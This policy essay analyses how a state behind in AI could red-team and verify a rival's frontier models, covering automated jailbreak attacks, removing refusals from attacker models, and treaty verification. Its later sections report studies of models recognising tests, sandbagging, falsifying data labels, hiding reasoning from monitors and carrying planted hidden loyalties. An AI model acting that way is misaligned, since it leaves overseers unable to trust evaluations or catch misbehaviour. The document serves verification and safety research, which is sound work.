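A home model is the easiest to trust. The state has the model's parameters, so it can remove the refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers, and it can keep the records to itself. The drawback is the capability gap, which lowers the success rate, especially against a well-protected target. The delegates also have to decide where to run the model. If it runs in Beijing, the target's answers, some of them dangerous, have to leave the host's building. If it runs on site, the delegates have to carry their country's best model into a rival's territory. An open-weight model is already public,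 so taking it abroad reveals no secrets, and it might be the better choice even if a slightly stronger unpublished model exists.

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a foreign one would add little for a Chinese delegation but a lot for a state with a weak AI industry, which could download a Chinese model only months behind the American leaders. Tse and colleagues caution that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain. The publisher might also have hidden something in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours such as a quiet bias towards one country's interests, using 3,000 sample conversations that displayed the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. A publisher could presumably use the same method to make a model reluctant to attack its own country's products. The state using the model could look for this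 by comparing how well it attacks targets from several countries.

Renting a leading American model would remove the capability gap. Britain is comfortable depending on such models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a biosecurity laboratory that OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. A rival would have less reason to be comfortable. The rented model may refuse the work, the delegates can't retrain it, and access can end for political reasons, as it did for foreigners during the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence.

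The company would also log the delegates' work. The target runs on the host's computers, so the host can probably see every prompt that reaches it anyway, and renting the attacker model would additionally expose only the delegates' drafts and abandoned ideas. A worse problem is that the rented model might underperform. The company could give the delegation's account a weaker version, or train its models to write poor attacks on its own products. Delegates could check by having the rented model attack a target whose flaws they already know, but a company that expected the check could leave the model at full strength during the test.

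The delegates could also ask the host for a second copy of the target, without refusal training, and use it to attack the original. American companies already give their own government similar access. When CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Because the copy would be as capable as the target, it's probably the best attacker available for testing safeguards. But it's the worst one for testing honesty, because if the target conceals something, the copy may well conceal it too. The host would also prepare the copy and could weaken it.

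A delegation can use several attackers and count all their successes. Running the copy and the home model on the same requests would also let the delegates check on the host. If the copy succeeded on fewer requests than a home model half a year behind it, they would have good reason to suspect that someone had weakened the copy.

### Grading the answers

During an automated attack, a judge model gives the attacker feedback on how close its last attempt came. Panfilov and colleagues used each attacker model as its own judge, and found that the choice of judge did not affect the success rate when the attacker had many attempts. A lagging state's own model should therefore be good enough to guide an attack.

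Deciding afterwards which answers are dangerous is harder. Reading the 40,000 answers that a full HarmBench campaign could produce would take over 1,300 hours at two minutes each, more than twice the delegation's 600, so a judge model has to sort them first. If it flags 2,000, the delegates can read those in under 70 hours, and specialists could then read a random 200 of the 38,000 it rejected. If none of the 200 is dangerous, the share of dangerous answers among all the rejected ones is below about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which means the judge could still have missed more than 500.

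A delegation can find failures with a judge that can't follow expert-level chemistry, but a null result would be much less convincing. A rented judge would follow more of the chemistry and expose little, since the target's developer could already see the answers. The delegates would have to regrade a sample by hand to be sure the judge wasn't overlooking failures.

### Computing power for long runs

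Testers measure computing budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI found that, until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models got stuck. Since November 2025, leading models have benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much larger token budgets help. On about 8 percent of the institute's short hacking tasks, models succeeded only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million. The institute also estimated the longest hacking task that a leading model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. It was roughly two hours with 2.5 million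 tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Extra tokens helped little on a test of health questions, where a model can't check its own work as it can when it runs code.

The target runs on the host's computers, so the host controls the token budget. By allowing 2.5 million tokens per task instead of 50 million, it could make a 14-hour model look like a two-hour model without altering the model. The two states would need to agree on the token budget in advance, as they would on which model the visitors see.

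The cost is modest for tasks of a few hours. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, ten runs of 50 million tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks, the number that AISI analysed, would cost about $78,000. But AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work, so a single attempt at a week-long task would cost thousands of dollars. An agent also does much of a long task step by step, and more chips don't speed up that part, so only a few of the longest runs would fit into a three-week visit.

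A team limited to a small number of runs can still use them efficiently. UK AISI describes a method that adjusts the number of runs during the test. It stops running tasks whose results are already precise and uses the remaining budget on the uncertain ones.

The delegation has to provide the chips for its own attacker and judge. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took 700,000 GPU hours. To match that in three weeks, the delegation would need about 1,400 of Nvidia's A100 chips running day and night. Britain's institute, UK AISI, says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. China could surely find 1,400 chips of a 2020 design, but its testers may not get them easily. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion piece for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin write that Chinese companies, evaluators and agencies all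 lack enough computing power for testing.

### Skill, and how much of it AI can replace

AuditBench isolates elicitation skill unusually well because Sheshadri and colleagues changed the investigating agent's tools while keeping its underlying model the same. Three tools that exposed the target's behaviour in unusual ways did no better than plain chat when the agent had to operate them itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of these tools, the agent never used it. When the agent had a helper model to write the inputs, the same three tools performed best of all.

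Another tool, which altered the target's internal processing to make it more honest, lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5 percent with plain chat to 22 percent, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed up the false leads. Careful engineering helped a lot on easy targets, but on the hardest ones no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a future frontier model will resemble.

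A lagging state can acquire much of this skill at home. Sheshadri and colleagues published their agent and all their target models, including a set built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. China's best models of 2026, one of which matched the larger Opus 4.5 in a British network test, could probably do the job at least as well. But Sheshadri and colleagues used only one investigator model, so their results don't show how much worse a weaker one would perform. Their results suggest that tool design may matter less as agents become more capable, which implies that a team with weaker agents has to put more work into its tools.

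Anthropic has gone further and had AI agents do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem that resembles a lagging state's. The score is the share of the stronger model's potential that the training brings out. According to The Decoder, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. A government could easily afford that, and Wen and colleagues published their code. But the agents trained only very small models, and the gain vanished when Anthropic applied the best method to one of its commercial models.

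In a later experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to make a small Google model less deceptive. Claude's methods closed an average of 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for those of six experienced researchers. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and the result came close to the released model's alignment scores. A weaker model can evidently do useful safety work on a stronger one. But all these results come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, and the agents were repairing models rather than finding their flaws.

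The agents also had feedback that an inspector often lacks. According to Anthropic, each of the nine agents could send an idea to a server and get back a score. Inspectors searching for jailbreaks can get similar feedback by having a judge model grade every attempt, but this doesn't work for hidden dishonesty, because nobody on the delegation knows the right answer. AI agents will therefore probably make up for missing skill in testing safeguards long before they do so in testing honesty.

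Experience with the newest models is harder to get. Extra tokens began to improve results only recently, so a tester who learned on older models would stop runs too early. Experts who had worked only with home models four to seven months behind would be slightly out of date in this way. The British institute has another advantage because many of its staff previously worked at the companies whose models they test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, then turning to an algorithm of their own when it refused. A lagging state could assemble the same mix of people and software, but its experts would have had less practice on the newest models.

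Software is the easiest input to get. Anyone can use Inspect, as the Shanghai laboratory did, and Panfilov and colleagues have published their attack code. A suspicious delegation can read all this code before relying on it. But much of the best test material is private, and the target model may have trained on the public tasks, so a delegation would have to write its own tasks.

### Specialists who don't need a frontier model

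Biologists, chemists, weapons scientists and hackers learned their trades without frontier AI. They know where a real attacker would get stuck, so they can write requests that test whether a model would help. They can also tell a working procedure from a plausible but wrong one. CAISI, a small office, gets this expertise from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government that advises on its evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. China could organise something similar. It has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and its experts in the other fields are probably as good as those of the leading state.

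How easily specialists can check an answer depends on the field. In hacking, they can run the exploit on a test machine to see whether it works. In biology, a firm answer may take weeks in a laboratory, and UK AISI's finding that models beat PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting suggests that an expert's opinion alone will become less reliable. In nuclear matters, a Chinese weapons scientist who tells the hosts that an answer is correct also reveals something about what China knows. The delegates could limit their reports to whether the model refused, but those reports would leave out whether its answers were any good.

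Human comparison groups show whether a model helps people more than the resources they already have. A typical study gives one group of novices the model and another only the internet, and compares how many complete a task. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, a study needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A lagging state has plenty of novices and could run the internet-only group at home. The other 62 would need to use the target model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and the host might not let that many foreigners use it. The host could recruit the volunteers itself while the delegates watched, but the delegates would then depend on the host for half of the evidence.

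Panfilov and colleagues point out that human testers have also discovered several kinds of attack that automated systems don't come up with by themselves, and that these attacks often work on many models. But human testers overlook strange, effective inputs that automated searches with access to a model's internals can find. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that unaided people will become weaker attackers, assuming that a person is equivalent to a model scoring 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, roughly the level that leading models have now reached. The specialists' knowledge of what is dangerous should stay useful for longer, because a tester needs it to grade an answer no matter how the attack was found.

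### Money, staff and organisation

Press reports put the budget of the British institute at about $90 million a year and that of its American counterpart at $15 million. The British number is consistent with UK AISI's own figure of £66 million per financial year, which is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October 2026 the Treasury announced a further £120 million, without stating over how many years.

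Estimates of the American budget depend on what is counted. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's budget at $11.0 million. A letter to congressional appropriators on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) gives $10 million. Transformer's $15 million figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. For the next fiscal year, NIST has requested $28.0 million for CAISI, partly to analyse leading Chinese models.

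The American body has also changed its name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials. Britain's new government is disbanding the department that housed the British institute, according to Computer Weekly. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that setting up a new department takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

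According to Transformer, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, and system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. Both institutes get models before release and can use the best American models as tools, so a capability gap can't explain the difference. Money and staff are the obvious explanation. However, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and may have reported flaws privately.

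A lagging state with an AI industry could afford either budget. Thirty specialists at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $7.5 million a year, and repeating OpenAI's entire automated search would add about $1 million.

China's difficulty is organisation. According to Lee and Hedlin, authority over AI is split between the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others, and some agencies lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. The members of a Chinese delegation may therefore never have worked together, and someone with authority would have to get a company to provide its best model for the team to attack with. The government has broad powers over its technology companies, so it could arrange this if it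 wanted to. But the team would still need to practise together before the visit, on targets with planted flaws.

| Input | What a lagging state can use | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Home model without refusals, plus a copy of the target if the host agrees | An attacker as strong as the target that the host doesn't control |
| Judge model | Home model to sort answers, specialists to check samples | Reliable automatic grading of expert-level answers |
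| Computing power | Its own chips for the attacker and judge | Control over the target's token budget |
| Elicitation skill | Practice on open-weight models with public tools | Experience with the newest closed models |
| Specialists | Its own biologists, chemists, weapons scientists and hackers | A way to grade nuclear answers without giving away secrets |
| Human comparison groups | Volunteers at home for the group without the model | Permission for the other volunteers to use the target |
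| Software | Free public frameworks | Private tasks and realistic simulations |
| Organisation and money | A budget of tens of millions of dollars | In China, a standing team with the authority to get models and chips |

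## Can a weaker tester catch a model that behaves differently under test?

Computing power, tools and specialists help a delegation find failures that the model shows during the test. They help much less if the model behaves well only because someone is testing it. Hidden behaviour is harder to find than a jailbreak, because a failed attempt gives the delegates no hint about where to look next. The model or its developer may also be working against them.

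### Models that recognise a test

GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. When OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks, its written reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that a task was impossible on purpose. This is harmless in itself, but a model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a customer, and its good results are then weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

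Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a very high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the very high setting was 27.7 percent. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given how often Astra showed awareness of being tested and how little time Apollo had.

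In one of Apollo's tests, which simulated a research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A delegation that ran this test on Astra only 100 times would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification.

Anthropic's models show the same problem. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card describes evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so counting remarks in a model's reasoning misses some of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of each of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator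 that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model had voiced its awareness too often.

Developers can also check whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal signals of test awareness, according to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, increased modestly, and most other results hardly changed. Delegates could run this check only if the host gave them white-box access.

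A lagging state's testers could easily mismeasure a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) give models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. A question that works well on one model can do no better than chance on another, so a question tuned on a Chinese model might make an American one look unaware. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the results and could change which models ranked as most aware.

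More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. UK AISI adapted a public tool to simulate a coding assistant at work inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often in the simulation than in the original tool. The institute compared the simulation with its own staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) later used this kind of setting to test whether four models would sabotage safety research and, separately, whether they could distinguish a test from real use.

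OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks using Astra, while another model imitated the computer systems' responses. Astra's reasoning still showed test awareness in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. A judge model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

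A Chinese delegation would have no such record of ordinary use to copy, since its staff cannot legitimately use the American services at home. The host could supply samples, but the host would choose which ones to share.

Awareness also changes how much the capability gap matters. If a model recognises a test in some runs and not in others, testers can simply do more runs. If 41 percent of runs are useless, 10,000 runs yield about 5,900 useful ones. Testing suffers much more if the model recognises the visit as a whole and behaves well throughout. Suppose this has a probability of 50 percent, and the prior probability of a serious flaw is also 50 percent. A strong tester who would otherwise find the flaw 90 percent of the time now finds it 45 percent of the time, and a null result lowers the probability of a flaw to 35 percent. A weak tester, whose power drops from 30 to 15 percent, lowers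 it to 46 percent. Without awareness, a null result would lower it to 9 percent for the strong tester and 41 percent for the weak one. Awareness narrows the gap between them only because the strong tester now learns so little. The strong tester can regain its lead by building tests that the model doesn't recognise.

### Models that underperform on purpose

OpenAI produced an example of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, so an outsider who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model.

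Astra has also done something like this without being told to. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI investigation in which Astra completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than matched tasks that were not. Much of the difference remained after OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra openly refused or stated that it meant to withhold help. But UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in its own test, so the behaviour seems to depend on the setting.

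Until recently, the best chance of catching a model in the act was to read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has become harder with Astra, which is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. The system card has measurements from OpenAI, Apollo and UK AISI:

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a test (Apollo) | 27.7% | not measured | 41.1% |
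| Model follows instructions about the form of its own reasoning, at medium length (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor reading the reasoning catches underperformance on WMDP, after the model was told to avoid detection (OpenAI) | not given | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Length of mathematics task solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

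The last row matters because a model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. UK AISI warns that its estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught almost none of the WMDP underperformance by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

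These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do, not how often it would do it. Astra also seems unable to hide long chains of reasoning inside unrelated text, which limits covert behaviour to tasks that need little or no written reasoning. But OpenAI caught so little, even with full access and an equally strong model as monitor, that a delegation using the same method with a weaker monitor is unlikely to do better. With ordinary access, the delegation would have even less to read, because customers get only a summary of the reasoning. UK AISI found that up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

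One method requires neither access to the model's internals nor a strong model of the tester's own. Psychologists use it to detect patients who are faking memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who really doesn't know the answers scores at about chance, so a score well below chance means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. With four options and 100 questions, an honest guesser gets 16 or fewer right only about 2 percent of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small AI models told to underperform, and found that they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. The method would also have missed Astra, which scored 68.9 percent, because it detects only fakers who score well below chance.

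### What blind exercises found

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that read the model's internals could recover the goal, while simply asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

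The British exercise on sandbagging went much worse for the testers, who classified one of five models correctly, then two. Reading the answers and varying the prompts had mostly worked in a practice round, when the people preparing the models made only a token effort. When they made a serious effort, Taylor and colleagues' testers said they were confident that only one of the five models was fit for release, and it was one of the two underperformers. A tool that read the models' internals for signs of deception correctly pointed to an underperformer on many tests, but it also reacted to odd habits in models that weren't underperforming, and the testers didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

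Retraining on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both models that were deliberately underperforming. The testers caught one this way but ran out of time before trying the method on the task where the other was hiding its ability. Later analysis suggests they would probably have caught that one too. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not hiding any ability, so the method is better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that it was underperforming deliberately.

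A hidden loyalty may be even harder to find than a hidden ability. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in small open-weight models, which showed it only in particular circumstances. Five standard black-box methods never detected the loyalty when the auditors didn't know who the politician was. Real delegates would probably start in a better position, since they would suspect a loyalty to the host's government. But even when the auditors knew the politician, the best result for any method on any model was 17 percent of attempts, and many combinations of method and model found nothing.

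Some flaws also appear only when certain people use the model. In Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, one model gave researchers from a particular company nothing but praise and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigating agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. A black-box tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Foreign inspectors could easily miss a flaw like this because they might not resemble the people who trigger it.

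Shenoy and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sabotage from complete work records. A human expert, standing in for a future deceptive model, carried out ten small AI safety research projects honestly and also produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five human auditors, who had AI assistants and could rerun experiments, then examined the records one at a time, with 90 minutes for each. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, they would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59 percent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

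At one threshold that Shenoy and colleagues report, the auditors flagged 51 percent of the sabotaged records and 31 percent of the honest ones. If the probability of sabotage is 50 percent before the audit, a flag raises it only to 62 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 42 percent. If sabotage is rare, most flags will be false. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one record in a hundred were sabotaged, fewer than 2 percent of the records flagged at a similar threshold would actually be sabotaged.

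### Did access or ability count for more?

None of these exercises varied both the tester's access and the tester's AI on the same targets, so the comparison has to combine results from separate exercises.

Shenoy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a tester's AI ability matters. They also gave the records to nine AI models, which could not run experiments. The best, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, told sabotaged records from honest ones 74 and 73 percent of the time, and both identified more of the specific faults than the average human auditor. Weaker models scored near or below the humans. Across the models, general ability correlated at 0.84 with identifying the faults and at 0.59 with distinguishing sabotaged from honest records.

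With only nine models, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 0.97 for the first and from slightly below zero to 0.9 for the second. The advantage of the best models over the humans is also uncertain. Still, models that couldn't run experiments did at least as well as people who could, so in this exercise the auditor's ability seems to have mattered more than access to run experiments. A lagging state's auditing model would probably miss faults that an American one finds, and the disadvantage would grow as records become too long for people to read.

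Access to a model's internals has been of limited help. On the easiest group of models in Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, tools that read or altered internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on the hardest groups they lowered it slightly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that lie detectors get most of the benefit of access from a model's last internal layer. Deeper access did not seem to help when the deception differed from the kind the detector was trained on, as a rival's almost certainly would.

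Retraining the model and reading its full reasoning are more valuable. Retraining recovered hidden ability that careful testers had missed for 160 hours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases, in which black-box success closely tracked how often the model stated its bias in its reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). The auditor was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model run on the researchers' own machines. They picked it by comparing several candidates with GPT-5 on a small sample, so a fairly modest model can evidently do this work when the target writes down what it is doing. When the target writes down less, as Astra does, even a stronger auditor has less to read.

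For catching deliberate underperformance, the right access therefore probably matters more than a lead of several months in AI ability. A delegation with a Chinese auditing model and the right to retrain the target would do better than one with the best American auditing model and only a chat window. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from one exercise with two underperforming models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained artificially to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own. For catching sabotage hidden in long records, the auditor's ability may matter more, although every auditor in that exercise already had the full record.

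### A model that hides by itself, and a state that tells it to

A model that conceals something on its own initiative deceives its developer too, so the host has its own reasons to want the truth. The host could let the delegates read the model's full reasoning, retrain copies of it and study records of its ordinary use. It could also lend them its best models as auditors, though a lent model might share the target's dishonesty.

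The host's own testers would still be stronger, but different auditors notice different things. When Shenoy and colleagues took the better of two human audits for each fault, the average score for identifying faults rose from 21.9 to 33.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two faults that no human had noticed, and humans identified one that no AI had. A delegation with different habits and a different home model could add to the host's findings even if it were worse on average. If the host cooperates, a lagging tester has a modest chance of catching a model that hides its behavior on its own.

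Even the leading state probably has only a modest ability to catch a model that behaves differently under test. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 planted faults had never been fully identified. No auditor noticed any part of the two attacks that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to catch. A capable model that could judge which of its actions were hard to detect would presumably choose those.

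A weaker tester's task is much harder when the leading state arranges the concealment. Models already underperform when told to. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory summarise an experiment in which researchers asked models to hit particular scores on a general-knowledge exam. Several closed models underperformed markedly, and models that were better at following instructions were more prone to it. Taylor and colleagues say their own exercise represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Their testers did badly even though they had the models' parameters and could choose how to examine them.

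Visiting delegates could retrain the model only if the host allowed it, and they would have to use the host's computers, so the host could interfere with the retraining or show them a different model. Their chances of catching a model that behaves differently under test would improve a good deal if they could hold its parameters on machines that both sides trusted. A leading state has strong reasons to refuse, because anyone who copied the parameters would have the model.

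A weaker tester has one useful check on a model that is already on sale, and it requires no AI. The delegates can compare the copy they receive with the version that customers use. If the public version answered 84.8 percent of 400 questions correctly and the inspected copy only 68.9 percent, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. It could still have an innocent cause, such as a smaller token budget, which the two sides would have to rule out before anyone alleged cheating.

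The comparison reveals hidden ability but not a hidden loyalty, which could be present in both copies. It also doesn't work for an unreleased model, which has no public version. If the delegates suspect the state rather than the model, they will need evidence from outside the model, such as inspections of hardware and training records.

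## Does the gap undermine verification between the states that matter most?

Britain has learned a lot about American models because American companies help its testers. A rival would get less help and trust that help less, so it would need its own tests. But rivals are rarely equally advanced in AI, and the one that is behind has weaker tools, less experience with the newest models and more to fear from them. If this is right, red-teaming works between states that hardly need it but not between rivals, which need it most.

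### The argument at full strength

Distrust raises the amount of evidence a government needs. If an ally and a rival will each accept a model once they put the probability of a serious flaw at 5 percent, an ally that starts at 20 percent can get there with one null result from a team that has a 79 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A rival that starts at 80 percent needs a team with almost a 99 percent chance. The rival also has the weaker attacker and judge models.

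The leading state has far less trouble testing the lagging state's models. CAISI downloads Chinese models and tests them on its own servers without asking Beijing. If an agreement relied on red-teaming, Washington could check compliance much better than Beijing could. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. The lagging state might not sign, or it might sign and never notice the other side cheating.

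The published lag probably understates the problem, because delegates who test a model already on sale may miss a stronger one the company is holding back.

Red-teaming can't detect some of the things a lagging state fears. An intelligence agency in the leading state could use a version of the model with no safeguards, and even the best tester couldn't discover this by attacking the public version. Two equal rivals would have the same problem, so an agreement would need other kinds of evidence even without a capability gap.

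### A gap of months

The gap between the United States and China is probably four to nine months. A Chinese team could still find plenty of failures in less protected models, but if it found none in the best-defended ones, that would be weaker evidence that they have none. The fact that the gap is only months is therefore a good reply to the argument when the aim is to find flaws, but a much weaker one when the aim is to rule them out.

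A short lag also lets the lagging state test the model again later. In seven months its best model should be about as capable as the leading state's best model is today. The host could seal a copy of the tested model after the visit and give the delegates its hash, a short code computed from the model's parameters that changes if anyone alters them. The delegates could then return and attack the same model with an equally capable one. Anti-doping agencies similarly store athletes' samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods. The second test would come too late to stop a release, and the company would be selling a newer model by then. But a host that expects the delegates to return has less to gain from hiding a flaw.

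The small gap creates a political problem, though. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued, according to the American broadcaster VOA, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions. If both are right, the leader is most willing to talk when it is well ahead, which is also when the follower is least able to check the leader's models.

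### Evidence from outside the model

Arms inspectors have often avoided the problem of unequal skill by counting things. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's missiles and warheads, and neither side needed to be better at designing missiles to do so.

Baker and colleagues look for similar checks on AI in a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state trained its declared models the way it claims, and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. They also have to account for the use of known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones. Red-teaming helps check the models' properties. The other tasks concern which models exist and what the chips have been doing.

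For these tasks Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully:

| Layer | How it would work | What the checking state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Chip expertise, and trust in the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted |
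| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for the chips' capacity | Sensors and a small computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Laws that protect them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to the right people |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their usual means | Agencies it probably already has |

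None of these obviously requires the checking state to have the better AI models. In the sensor layer, for example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days of capacity over 90 days. The operator declares what it ran, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. If the operator had falsified 5 percent of the pieces, 60 random reruns would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If genuine work then accounts for 95 percent of the capacity, the unexplained remainder equals 500 chips running for the whole period, which is too few for a frontier training run.

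But twenty such data centres would have 10,000 unexplained chips between them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect cheating states to spread a secret training run over many sites, so they would monitor even fairly small data centres. One of their more promising ideas is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they couldn't efficiently join a distributed training run.

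Scher and Thiergart also consider how to find the chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This takes political permission but hardly any technology. For states that won't grant permission, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need little or no access, including satellite and thermal images, power consumption, customs records and financial intelligence. A cheating state could build underground, pump its waste heat into a lake, buy through shell companies or use older chips, but each of these costs money and involves more people.

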